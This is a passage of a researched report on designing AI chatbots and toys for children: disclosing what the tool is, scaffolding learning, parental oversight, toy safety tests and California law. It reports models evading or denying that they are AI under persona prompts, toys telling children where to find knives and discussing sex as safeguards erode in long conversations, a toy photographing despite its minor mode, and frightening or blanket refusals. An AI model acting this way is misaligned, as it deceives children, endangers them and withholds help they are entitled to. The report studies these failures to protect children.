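| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

The paper's abstract describes the two styles as similarly helpful, but the gap in average helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, so it would be risky to conclude that plain wording has no drawbacks.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure, because the plain chatbot was also stiffer. It answered a hurt child with "Research shows clearly sharing feelings can help improve teamwork." The study had no version that was warm and still said it was software, as in the replies suggested for Bruno. Warmth alone may also raise trust. Among the pupils who programmed Alexa, those who found it friendlier tended to find it more trustworthy, and Ozturk and colleagues suggest that kindness helps make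 an AI seem trustworthy, particularly to younger pupils.

Participants who preferred the friendly style reported worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plain style or liked both. The study can't show why, but it suggests that many of the children who most like hearing "I care" from a chatbot also have the most reason to want it to be true.

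### Does the model admit to being an AI?

Explaining to a child what the tool is won't help if the tool says something different when the child asks. *Disclosure By Design*, published in March 2026 by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Southampton, tested whether models say they are AI. It did not test children. The researchers asked six text models 20 versions of a question such as "Are you a human?" under various system prompts, and counted only clear statements that the model was an AI as disclosure.

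With a system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", most models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When the prompt gave the model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, most models did so less than 50% of the time. Some replies were evasive rather than false, like "am I a human? That's kinda deep for me." When the prompt told the model not to say it was an AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time.

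This is a problem for children's products because many of them have a persona. A developer who writes "You are Bruno, a bear who lives in the forest" might deceive a child without intending to. The personas in the examples were human, though, and a model might drop a bear persona more readily. The models included GPT-4o, which is old by now, and each conversation was only one question long. A developer should treat these results as a reason to test their own character, not as an estimate of how often it will fail.

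This testing should use questions children really ask. The researchers reasonably allow a model playing a role to answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", because an adult who set up the game knows what it is. But a 6-year-old who asks "Do you have a mum?" may be playing or may want to know. "Are you real?" is also harder to classify than "Are you a human?"

One fix the researchers propose is separate software that detects questions about what the tool is and intervenes when the model's answer is evasive. This would suit toys well. The software could play an answer that a person wrote in advance, so the wording would stay the same however Bruno's character developed, provided the software recognised the question.

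### When should the tool say it?

The entries in this table are judgements, because none of the experiments above compared these options with children.

| Way of disclosing | Will the child pay attention? | Will it last? | Does it interrupt play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once at the start | Often not, if they are keen to begin | Probably not for weeks | Very little |
| Repeated reminders | At first, then less | Better, unless the child tunes them out | Yes |
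| When the child asks | Yes | Fairly well | No, the child has already paused |
| Through voice or appearance | Only if they know what the cue means | The cue is always there | No |
| Letting the child look inside | Yes, as an activity | Perhaps best of all | No, if it is a separate activity |

An opening message reaches whoever first switches on the toy, who may be a parent. A younger sibling who starts using it later will not have heard the message. Repeating "Remember, I'm a computer program" every few minutes would reach that child, but it would spoil a story, and most children would soon ignore it.

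The timing of reminders matters as well as their frequency. Şahin recommends reminding children, within reason, that they are using a tool, but also cites a 2026 article in which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that such reminders can be risky. For example, if a child has just said that nobody likes her, the tool's first reply should not be "I'm not a person."

A tool that says what it is only when asked avoids interrupting the child, but it doesn't help a child who never thinks to ask. Visible and audible cues partly solve this. A label on a screen is a weak cue because a 5-year-old can't read it, and *Disclosure By Design* notes that the print is small on some adult chatbots. An openly artificial voice is harder to miss, but someone has to explain once what it means.

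Looking inside takes the most work and allows the most detail. Dangol describes CLIP4KIDS, a set of tools in which children show pictures to an image-recognition model and see how it labels them. In one activity, children made monsters and set up a "smart lock" to let monsters in. The model labelled one group's creation as not a monster, with 96% confidence, so the lock kept it out. A result like this can show children that an AI may be confident about something they know better.

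Such activities may work best with subjects from the child's own background. In *Mediating Culture* (Dangol, Newman and colleagues, 2024), 13 children explored ChatGPT and other AI over five sessions. They were more likely to notice how the AI reflected a particular culture when the content matched their own background. Asking for a picture of a festival the child celebrates could therefore teach them more than asking for a picture of an unfamiliar one.

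We would combine several of these. The toy could introduce itself aloud with a parent present, keep an artificial voice throughout, and answer reliably whenever a child asks what it is. It could repeat the introduction between games for a new child or after a long break. The toy or app could also include a ten-minute activity for looking inside, for the family to use at any time.

### Who can hear this?

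An 8-year-old in Druga and Ko's study asked Alexa, "does everything you say really get texted to someone?" A child won't get the answer to that question from a long privacy policy.

A notice for children should cover when the tool is listening, where the words go, who can read or hear them, how long the company keeps them and how to delete them. For a 6-year-old, a toy could say the most important parts aloud: "When my light is green, I can hear you. Your words go to a computer at the company that made me. Your grown-ups can read them." An 11-year-old could read a fuller version on one screen: "We keep your chats for 30 days. Your parent can read them. Our staff may read some of them to fix problems. You can ask your parent to delete them." A general assurance such as "We keep your data safe" should not replace any of these details.

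Like Bruno's warning about secrets, the notice must describe the product accurately and come before the child confides anything. A parent can check whether the child understood it by asking, "If you told Bruno a secret, who could find out?" A child who answers "nobody" hasn't understood, even if they can repeat the notice word for word.

Adults have to decide how a company may use a 6-year-old's data, however clear the notice is. A child that age can learn that Mum can read the chat, but can't weigh up what it might mean for a company to keep a recording of their voice for years.

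### Knowing it's a machine and liking it anyway

A fair objection to these explanations is that children can know something is a machine and still treat it as company. In *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, young children knew that the robot Tega wasn't human but said they felt about as close to it as to a pet, a favourite toy or a parent. The scale may not measure closeness precisely, given that the robot scored about as high as a parent. Van Straten said in the University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021) that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the robots' limits.

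Experiments have had mixed results on whether disclosure makes children feel less close to a robot. In the study with 144 children, the difference was 0.14 points, but a study that size would miss a real difference that small about four times in five. The study with 276 children found a reliable drop. In a third, by van Straten, Peter and Kühne, 168 children aged 7 to 10 met a Nao robot, and some of them could see that a person was operating it. Those children thought the robot was less human-like, but felt just as close to it and trusted it just as much. Disclosure most likely reduces closeness a little or not at all.

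Disclosure may not fully change how children classify a robot, either. After 14 explanations, the children in the 2020 study placed Nao at 6.0 on a scale from 1 (human) to 9 (machine), while the other children placed it at 5.0. Festerling and Siraj suggest that such answers need not be mistakes. Children who grow up with talking machines may have a different idea from their parents of what is special about people, and more explanation won't remove a disagreement about what the categories are.

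The objection is right about affection. A 7-year-old who says "It's a computer" and then kisses the toy goodnight hasn't misunderstood anything. But the main aim of disclosure can reasonably be to correct expectations that could leave a child hurt or frightened, such as that the toy will keep a secret, fetch help or feel lonely in the cupboard. Disclosure can't make up for a toy programmed to beg a child to stay.

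### "Are you real?"

A child who asks what the tool is may want to know whether the toy is alive, whether a person is talking through it, or whether Bruno exists outside the game. The answer has to work for all of these questions without lecturing the child.

| Child | Answer |
|---|---|
| Aged 6, asking a toy | "I'm a real toy, but I'm not alive, and there's nobody inside me. A computer works out what I say." |
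| Aged 11, asking a chatbot | "I'm an AI. That means I'm a computer program, and no person is writing these messages. I learned patterns from a huge amount of text, and I use them to predict which words should come next. You can ask me who made me or who can read this chat." |

The first answer begins with "a real toy" because "No, I'm not real" would puzzle a child who is holding the toy. It includes "There's nobody inside me" because one of the preschoolers in Xu's study drew a girl inside the speaker. It leaves out "AI" because a 6-year-old may not know the word.

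It also leaves out feelings. The children aged 6 to 10 studied by Langer and colleagues already thought that an AI could feel less than a teacher could, but they thought it was about as able as a teacher to think for itself and make decisions. Many children will therefore learn more from "a computer works out what I say" than from "I can't feel sad". Mentioning one ability could leave children guessing about the others. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi raise this problem about their first experiment, in which descriptions of robots listed what each could do but not what it couldn't. If the child then asks whether Bruno gets sad, Bruno should clearly say no.

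The second answer can use "AI" because it explains the word at once. It then addresses whether a person is writing the replies, a more practical question for an 11-year-old, who may have met chatbots inside messaging apps where real people also write. If staff sometimes take over the chat, the product can't use that sentence. The part about patterns addresses two ideas that were common among the children at the science event: that AI is simply smart, and that programmers gave it the answers. It omits later stages of training, in which developers adjust the model using ratings of its answers, but the tool can explain those if the child asks a second question.

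No experiment has tested either answer on children. The version for a 6-year-old has weaker support because the children in the disclosure experiments were at least 7. A developer could learn a lot by reading that version to a few 6-year-olds and asking each to explain to a puppet what Bruno is.

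## How should the work be shared between the tool, the child and the adults around them?

An 11-year-old can understand what a chatbot is and still have it write her book report. However well a tool explains what it is, its designer still has to decide how much of a task it should do. The tool can answer by giving the child the fact or the finished work. It can ask questions and give hints until the child finds the answer. Or it can build a story, song or picture with the child, with each adding parts.

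How much the tool should do depends on what the child is trying to get from the task. A 7-year-old who wonders whether fish sleep needs an answer rather than a quiz, but when he is learning to subtract, he needs to do the subtracting. A reasonable rule is that the tool can do any part of the work except the part the child is there to learn. It can spell "catastrophe" for a 9-year-old who is writing a story, but not for one who is doing a spelling exercise. Software often can't tell these situations apart, so it may have to ask, "Are you practising this, or do you just need it?"

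### Help that goes away

Scaffolding is help that lets a child do a task they couldn't yet do alone, and that the helper withdraws as the child improves. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the range of such tasks the zone of proximal development. A child learns little from easier tasks and ends up copying on harder ones.

*If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) quotes a boy called Jude who was stuck on 457 ÷ 9. He wanted a reminder of how long division works, because getting the exact answer "would be cheating". A tutor could start by asking what he has tried. If he doesn't know where to begin, it can ask how many nines fit into 45. He might say five, bring down the 7, see that 9 doesn't go into 7, and write "5 remainder 7".

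A boy divides 457 by 9 and gets 5 remainder 7. He has left out a zero, which is a common mistake, and the correct answer is 50 remainder 7. The tutor could correct him, but it could also ask him to multiply 5 by 9. He gets 45, which is far from 457, and now has a good chance of finding the missing zero himself.

The tutor then sets 365 ÷ 6, where the zero is just as easy to forget, and offers no hint unless Jude asks. If he forgets it again, the tutor says only "Check by multiplying." On the third sum, it says nothing until he has finished. Without this last stage, Jude might learn to divide only when prompted through each step. Molenaar (2022) describes a prototype maths system that gradually left pupils to monitor their own work, with signs that they came to depend less on its prompts.

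### A cartoon character that listens

In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues tested a simple form of scaffolding with 246 children aged 4 to 7, nearly all Hispanic, at a school in the western United States. The children watched two 11-minute episodes of the PBS Kids cartoon *Elinor Wonders Why*, one about making a cardboard car go faster and one about why snakes shed their skin.

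One group saw the ordinary broadcast. In a second version, Elinor asked about ten questions per episode, paused for a fixed time and gave the same reply whatever the child said. In the conversational version, software transcribed the child's answer, sorted it into a category the researchers had prepared, and played the reply written for that category.

If a child couldn't say what had made the car faster, the conversational Elinor listed three changes (a new colour, a cupholder and a streamlined shape) and asked which one had worked. If the child was wrong again, she explained the answer and the story went on.

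| Version | Children | Average test score, out of 45 | Elinor's questions answered at first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, no questions | 86 | 25.1 | – |
| Questions with a fixed reply | 79 | 26.9 | 69% |
| Questions with a matching reply | 81 | 28.4 | 78% |

After adjusting for age, language and earlier science knowledge, Xu and colleagues found that children scored 0.32 standard deviations higher with the conversational version than with the broadcast, and 0.16 higher than with the version that gave fixed replies. So about half the benefit seems to come from asking questions and half from responding to the answers. The evidence for the benefit of responding is weaker. The main analysis left out four children with very low scores, and with them included, the advantage over fixed replies narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The children also took each test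 straight after the episode, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

Responding to children also encouraged them to keep answering. The two groups were about equally likely to answer the first question, but with each later question the odds of an answer rose by about 5% in the conversational version and hardly changed in the other.

### From fixed lines to a language model

*Mathemyths* (Zhang, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) used generative AI for a freer task. In the study, 35 children aged 4 to 8 made up two short stories, either with a speaker running GPT-4 or with a trained researcher. Both partners worked six maths words, including "half", "equal" and "estimate", into the plot and explained them. In a sample story, a panda called Lucy looks for a treasure 100 steps away and has to find the halfway point. The program suggests an idea and asks an easier question if a child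 says "I don't know", and asks for more if a child gives only a few words.

On a test of the six words, average scores rose from 17.1 to 19.5 out of 36 with the AI and from 16.2 to 18.3 with the researcher. Zhang and colleagues describe the learning as comparable, but the groups had only 19 and 16 children, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference. All the children took nearly the same test twice, and no group went without the stories, so some of the gain in each group may have come from practice.

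Children gave uncertain replies such as "I don't know" to 9.9% of the AI's questions and 1.8% of the researcher's. Some of GPT-4's questions were strange, such as how the characters could use a cloud to speed up their journey. A hint doesn't help much when the question makes little sense, so developers should check the questions as carefully as the answers.

Figueiredo based the scaffolding on what families already do. Over seven weeks, 23 Brazilians (children aged 9 to 11, parents and teachers) took part in online interviews and observations. The children used assistants for school, for finding things out and for fun, mostly on phones and tablets. Figueiredo turned the way parents help with homework into structured instructions called "recipes". These are the same instructions that made GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers more readable.

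With a recipe, the model also asked more questions, and they were deeper and more varied. This shows that developers can get a model to scaffold with instructions, but not that children learn more. A tool could score well on these measures by asking a 9-year-old six searching questions, even if the child was too tired for them.

### What is left when the AI is gone

The children who watched Elinor or told stories with GPT-4 took their tests without AI help, but each had only a short session beforehand with a tool that mostly asked questions. The evidence on tools that just give answers comes from older students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted GPT-4 raised students' scores by 48% during maths practice, but lowered them by 17% on a later exam without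 it. Another group used a version set up to give the kind of help teachers recommended. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that those safeguards reduced the loss, but the experiment doesn't show that this group learned more than students without AI.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in everyday study, using 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to work on an on-screen graph. After ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems, by 31% in high school, 27% in college and 9% in middle school. They detected no change in grade 5, when pupils are about 10 or 11.

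The college students also seemed to retain less. On supervised tests, their odds of getting a word problem right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64% chance. The platform doesn't record who used a chatbot, so the role of AI is an inference, but a fairly strong one, because the drop in time appeared only in unsupervised tests.

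The grade 5 result is only partly reassuring. Younger pupils may have been using chatbots less, and the records end in the third quarter of 2025. The records don't show what happens to 10-year-olds who use a chatbot every evening.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI learned more in the same amount of time, and still did better a week later on a test without it. The fixed time may partly explain this result. Students who use AI to finish early will practise less, whereas students who have to work for the full time can use it to understand more. If this is right, companies that advertise homework "done in half the time" may be promoting a use of AI that reduces learning.

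### "You won't get any practice"

A group of 37 fifth-graders, aged 9 and 10, had predicted much of this while working with Dangol and colleagues in spring 2024. Over three one-hour sessions at their US school, they imagined, tried and judged generative AI. A boy called Max thought that a pupil who relied on AI would get most of the homework right but fail most tests, because the AI wouldn't be there.

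But some of the children hoped for an adviser to help them plan their time, and others for a partner for songwriting or video games. A few wanted AI to take over a chore completely. Ava hoped it would do her homework so that she had time for hobbies, but in the next session she warned that "you won't get any practice". Ora liked the idea of not having to play the piano for half an hour, but she also thought that high homework grades and low test grades could get a pupil expelled. Finn expected a pupil who relied on AI to end up without a job and "die of starvation".

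Dangol and colleagues had asked the pupils when human judgement was better than AI, which invited worries, and some of the punishments sound like things adults had told them. Michele Newman, who led a separate University of Washington study, told UW News (2024) that children in her study also tended to repeat familiar rules when asked about cheating. They had more to say about whether a friend should use AI to write them a birthday card, and some wanted to know how much of the card it would write.

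A child who thinks all AI help is forbidden may hide it for fear of punishment. A homework tool could keep a short record that the child can show a teacher, such as "3 hints, 0 answers". The child could then be honest about the help without having to remember every exchange, though schools would still have to decide what they allow.

When the pupils wrote their own criteria for judging AI, they listed accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity and friendliness. They didn't emphasise how much control they kept. So designers shouldn't expect children to seek out a tool that makes them do the work, even if they know why doing the work matters. For practice tasks, the tool should give hints first by default. After two or three honest attempts, it should show a full solution and then offer a new problem. If it never gives an answer, a frustrated child can get one from another chatbot in seconds.

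Hints should also be short. Hazel complained about a six-paragraph reply, and Clara found long paragraphs "very intimidating".

### Whose story is it?

Creative work has no wrong answers, so it is harder to notice when the tool has taken over from the child. Newman's team held six sessions with 12 children aged 7 to 13, who used ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and a music generator. The children often needed adults and other children to help them use the tools meaningfully. One boy writing a Star Wars story wanted ChatGPT to talk like Darth Vader, which it could do, but an adult had to walk him through asking for it.

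Other children changed their plans to suit the software. Newman told UW News that they might try an idea once and say, "It's not working, so I'm just going to change the idea." This worried Newman, who also said that giving up on an idea can be part of creating. It is a creative decision when a girl swaps her six-legged horse for an idea she likes better, but not when she swaps it because the software keeps drawing four legs. By the end of the sessions, some children were objecting that the results didn't express what they meant.

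Specific support seems to help children more than a good example does. Elgarf and colleagues (2021) had 7-and-8-year-olds tell stories with a character that offered fluent, surprising ideas, but found no evidence that the children became more creative. In a 2022 study of StoryDrawer, a system for children aged 6 to 10, AI sketched what children mentioned as they told a story and added sketches to suggest what might come next. The added sketches led to more ideas and more detail.

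Even helpful suggestions could make children's work more alike, and no single child would notice. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that ideas produced with AI can be more novel individually but more similar as a group. If the same happened in a primary school, a class of 25 might write better dragon stories that all describe much the same dragon.

One remedy is to keep the child's version visible. Suppose a 7-year-old types, "The dragon was sad becuase nobody came to his party." A tool that replaces this with a polished paragraph fixes the misspelling but also takes over the story. It could instead leave the sentence alone, underline "becuase" and ask whom the dragon invited. Anything the AI adds can appear beside the child's words in another colour, and the child should be able to remove it with one tap. For a picture, the child's drawing should stay on the screen next to the AI's version,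 so that the child can see what changed and undo it.

### What does a parent add?

Children tend to put more effort into talking with people than with AI. Xu, who led the Elinor study, suggested to Children and Screens that this may be because children want to impress a parent or teacher. Xu writes in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* that children are also more likely to steer a conversation with a person, adding their own thoughts and asking one question after another.

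Kim and colleagues compared Fluffo, the animated red panda, with parents as storytelling partners for 5- and 6-year-olds. Each child made a drawing with a parent and then told stories about it in three sessions of up to ten minutes each: one with Fluffo, one with the parent and one with both. The researchers varied the order of the first two sessions, but the joint session always came last.

| | Fluffo | Parent | Both |
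|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite session (19 children) | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Partner for next time (20 children, one unsure) | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Rate of conversational turns, compared with the parent session | 22% | 100% | 19% |

Half the children wanted to tell stories with both a parent and Fluffo next time. Few chose the parent alone, perhaps because they can tell stories with a parent any day. The slow turn-taking with Fluffo is hard to interpret because the researcher's checks delayed its replies.

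The children thought Fluffo had some imagination, as well as knowledge, senses and emotions. They rated it 3.7 out of 5 for abilities such as pretending and joking, and rated their parents 4.6.

During the stories, the children wore a cap that used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen, a rough sign of how hard parts of the brain are working. Children who more strongly believed that Fluffo could see and hear had more activity in the region linked to thinking about minds when they were alone with it (a correlation of 0.68) and less when the parent joined in (−0.66). There was no link when children were with the parent but not Fluffo. Kim and colleagues suggest that a parent helps a child make sense of the chatbot, so the child has less to work out.

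That may be right, but the children had already spent time with Fluffo by the joint session, and they may have been used to it or tired. The two correlations are also not fully independent. The analysis measured activity in each session against the child's own average across all three, so a high figure in one session tends to produce a low one in another. The recordings came from at most 18 children. The study is worth repeating with the order of sessions varied, but for now the brain data are weak evidence for involving a parent.

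There are also more ordinary reasons to involve parents. Xu's team made an AI reading partner for children aged 3 to 6, based on Rosita, a bilingual Sesame Street character. It reads aloud in Spanish or English, understands both, and gives the family questions to talk about. Xu reports that this supported children's language and led to richer family conversation. Parents took up the questions and connected the story to their child's own life, which the software couldn't do because it had no information about that life.

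### Making room for someone else

A storytelling app can use this approach by asking the child something only another person can answer, such as "What was the longest journey anyone in your family has made?" One question per story is probably enough. If nobody is around, the child should be able to skip it without losing anything.

Children can also help each other. Two 8-year-olds sharing a tablet have to agree on what the pirate wants before they can type it, and the argument may be the most valuable part of the exercise. When several people share a voice tool, it can mix up who is speaking, as the toy Gabbo did, so the design could have each person tap their own picture before talking.

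Figueiredo's review of earlier research adds that family devices can mix up users' profiles and show children unsuitable material. Separate child profiles would help, as would a "together" mode that keeps an older sister's questions out of a 6-year-old's history.

A parent can take over a task as completely as any chatbot. If a father dictates the answer to 457 ÷ 9, the child still doesn't do the thinking. In shared mode, the tool can give the adult a job that leaves the thinking to the child, such as "Ask Jude to show you how he checked it."

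### What should adults see?

A parent who wasn't in the room may want to know what happened, but few parents have time to read a full 40-minute conversation. A summary such as "Jude had a great learning session!" leaves out what he did. A useful one might be: "Jude practised long division. He left out a zero in the first sum, then solved two more without hints. Ask him how he checks an answer." The software should build this from recorded events, such as hints given and sums solved alone, because a language model summarising the conversation may wrongly report that "Jude now understands division".

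Summaries are more sensitive when the child has asked about something personal, such as her health or body. An 11-year-old who discovers that her father gets a list of her questions may ask a chatbot with fewer safeguards instead. But her father also has reasons to want to know what answers an AI gives her about her body.

A sensible compromise is for parents to see less as the child gets older. Parents of a 5- or 6-year-old can reasonably read everything, because the child can't judge the tool's answers and may not be able to report a bad one. By 10 or 11, the routine summary could cover schoolwork and time spent but leave out personal questions, with separate alerts for serious danger. The child should be able to read the summary before it goes out. Some parents will think a 10-year-old has no claim to privacy from them, and that disagreement is mostly about values. But researchers could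 test whether children hide more when adults can read more, by comparing families with different settings.

Controls can let adults replace some supervision with choices made in advance, such as whether a homework tool may reveal answers, which sources it can use and when it switches off for the night. Figueiredo recommends giving children a say in choosing content too. The default settings need to be good, because a busy parent may never change them.

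### When nobody is free

Several of the fifth-graders wanted AI because they had no one to help them. Mira's father was often busy when she needed help, and Roe had nobody to practise lines with before an audition. A tool that needs an attentive adult to work well would not work well for these children, who may have the most to gain from it.

The Elinor study suggests that some tools don't need an adult beside the child. An experimenter sat in a corner, out of the children's sight, and stepped in only when a child left the seat, which six children did. The 4-to-7-year-olds otherwise managed the conversation alone and still learned more than those who saw the broadcast. But Elinor had only a small set of prepared replies on two subjects. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar limit for language models, a "walled garden" that keeps the conversation to a narrow area. A 6-year-old can probably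 use a well-tested story game while a parent cooks. An open-ended chatbot can move to almost any subject, so a child of that age should have someone close by.

Adults can also help later, and briefly. The tool could save one thing for the child to share with family at dinner, a grandparent on the phone or a teacher on Monday. No activity should need a parent to unlock it. The adult doesn't need to know the subject or speak the school's language well. Jude can explain to his mother, who has forgotten long division, why the answer has a zero in it, and he will have to get the steps straight to do it.

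## Do products keep to such choices, and what does the law require?

A parent who cooks dinner while a 6-year-old talks to a toy relies on the company to have made it safe. Consumer groups test some of these toys every year, and the results vary widely between toys.

### What the toy tests found

The US PIRG Education Fund tested seven chatbot toys for its annual report *Trouble in Toyland 2026*, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Adults talked to the toys, sometimes long enough to show whether the safety filters would keep working.

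Two toys gave dangerous and sexually explicit answers, and both became less reliable as the conversations went on. The GoLabs AI Panda, which costs $120, gave a 10-point list of places to find knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as 3, suggested where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags.

The bunny said that people often keep plastic bags under the kitchen sink, and offered to help look. The same answer would help an adult who needed a bin liner. A filter for violent or sexual words will miss the danger, because it comes from the listener's age rather than the wording.

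Alilo had also failed a PIRG test in 2025, and told NBC News that December it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed" review. FoloToy responded better. It suspended sales in 2025 after PIRG found that its teddy bear, Kumma, would talk about sex at length and say where to find knives and matches. In 2026 Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Kumma costs $99, less than the panda, so price probably doesn't stop other companies from doing the same.

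PIRG also found that Curio's Grok and a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in "Minor Mode", which its maker says prevents new photos. A parent who had turned on Minor Mode would have had no reason to suspect that the toy was still taking photos.

Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the outputs from the AI toys it tested to be inappropriate for children, although every toy had guardrails around sensitive subjects. Testers probably raise those subjects much more often than children do, so families should see a lower rate. If a child raised a sensitive subject about once in 270 turns, and 27% of the toy's replies to those turns were inappropriate, about one in 1,000 of all its replies would be inappropriate.

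Refusals can go wrong too. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* describes a BBC investigation in which someone asked a teddy how babies are made. The toy apparently misheard and answered, "I can't help with killing you." The guardrail worked as designed, but on misheard words, and the reply would frighten many 5-year-olds more than a clumsy answer about babies. A refusal for this age group shouldn't name the thing it refuses to discuss.

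### What the shops did

Amazon, Walmart and Macy's pulled the toys that PIRG had flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. The coalition had found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age setting as 16 to 18. One listing offered a plush bunny with a ChatGPT connection for 3-year-olds, although ChatGPT's minimum age is 13.

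Amazon replied that sellers must follow the law and that it supports efforts to develop guardrails. It also says that brands need approval to sell AI toys, but Hale searched the US store in early December and still found some labelled for children (*Amazon Requires Approval for AI Toys, but Kid-Labeled Ones Still Showed Up*, 2026). A day later, IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reported that Amazon had removed AI toys aimed at children. Removing listings helps, but a seller can put the same software in another toy.

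### Child versions of general chatbots

In September 2025, Common Sense Media rated both the under-13 and teenage versions of Google's Gemini "high risk". It said they appeared to be the adult product with extra safety features, rather than products built for children. Google has since replaced the underlying models, so the rating is out of date, but the criticism would apply to any company that adds filters to an adult chatbot.

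Researchers have also built benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tested whether six models would refuse unsuitable questions from children, and the results varied substantially with the model and the system prompt. *Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) used 200 adversarial prompts, some for ages 7 to 12 and the rest for ages 13 to 17.

These benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but they mostly give high scores for refusing to answer. A chatbot that answers every question about death with "I can't discuss that" could score well and still let down a child whose hamster has died. The benchmarks also test one question at a time, so they can't detect the weakening of safeguards that PIRG found in long conversations.

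### Why one bad reply in a thousand matters

If a model produces an unsafe reply once in 100 and a filter catches nine out of ten of these, one unsafe reply in 1,000 gets through. A child who gets 50 replies a day gets 1,500 in 30 days, so the chance of getting at least one unsafe reply in that time is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%.

If one reply in 10,000 is unsafe, the chance that a given child gets an unsafe reply in a month falls to 14%. In a class of 25 children who each own the toy, the chance that at least one of them does is still about 98%.

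These calculations assume that replies are independent, but unsafe replies cluster, as speech recognition errors do. A child who is curious about knives will get more unsafe replies than one who talks only about horses. Fewer than 78% of children would therefore get an unsafe reply, but those who did would tend to get several.

Long conversations break the assumption in a more worrying way. As a conversation grows, the developer's instructions make up a smaller share of what the model reads. The model also tends to match the style of its earlier replies, so one slightly unsuitable answer makes another more likely. A filter that scores each reply separately may miss this drift because each change is small.

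Suppose that one reply in 10,000 is unsafe during the first 20 replies of a conversation, and one in 500 after that. Two children each get 50 replies a day:

| Pattern of use | Chance of an unsafe reply within 30 days |
|---|---|
| Five conversations of 10 replies | 14% |
| One conversation of 50 replies | 84% |

A company that tested only short conversations would report a rate of one in 10,000, which would be accurate for the first child and badly wrong for the second.

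### Open conversation or something narrower?

The simplest protection is to limit what the tool can say. The designs below run from the narrowest to the most open.

| Design | What can reach the child | What the child loses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded replies, as in the Elinor cartoon | Only lines that a person has checked | Answers to unexpected questions |
| A language model kept to one activity, as in *Mathemyths* | New sentences, mostly on one subject | Most other subjects |
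| Open conversation in short sessions | New sentences on any subject | Long stories and projects |
| Open conversation without limits | Anything the filters miss | Very little, when it works |

One person can check everything a narrow toy can say. If Bruno the bear had 500 recorded replies of ten seconds each, an adult could listen to all of them in under an hour and a half. Nobody can check every reply a language model might give, because it can produce a new sentence every time.

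As a compromise, a language model could work out what the child means and then choose from the checked replies. Bruno would understand "do fishes go night-night?" but could say only what a person had approved. He could still choose badly, for example by giving a cheerful reply to a sad child, and he would often have to say he didn't know. We think the added safety justifies these limits for a 5-year-old playing alone. An 11-year-old researching volcanoes would find such a tool useless, and needs open conversation with stronger checks.

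Short sessions help only if the software starts afresh each time, because the drift carries over if it reloads the whole previous conversation. Limits should count replies as well as minutes, because a child who talks quickly can get through a great many replies in half an hour.

### California's pause on AI toys

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, SB 867, bans the manufacture and sale of toys that include a "companion chatbot" until 1 January 2031. The enacted text (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 867*) sets no start date, so under the state's usual rule the ban begins on 1 January 2027.

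The law defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16. Because the definition includes "marketed", a seller who advertises a bear for 3-year-olds should not be able to escape the law with an age setting of 16. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in an adaptive, human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions.

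Under that definition, a toy's memory and friendliness affect whether the law covers it. A toy bear that greets a child by name and asks about the dragon they discussed yesterday is almost certainly covered, but one that plays recorded replies and forgets every conversation may not be, because it can't sustain a relationship. A court might have to decide. The law also exempts ordinary smart speakers that neither form relationships nor tend to provoke emotion, and video game characters that talk only about the game. The pause doesn't cover a tablet app with the same bear, because the app isn't a physical toy.

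According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867*, anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The existing chatbot law provides the same damages.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

A different law signed the same day, SB 1119, applies to apps and websites. It is also called "Adam's Law", after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it. The main duties start on 1 July 2027 and cover many of the choices discussed in earlier sections, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

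By default, a child's chatbot must not carry earlier conversations into new ones or send push notifications. It must also limit the child to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. So Bruno's app could remember a reading level, which counts as a preference, but probably not the plot of the dragon story unless a parent agreed.

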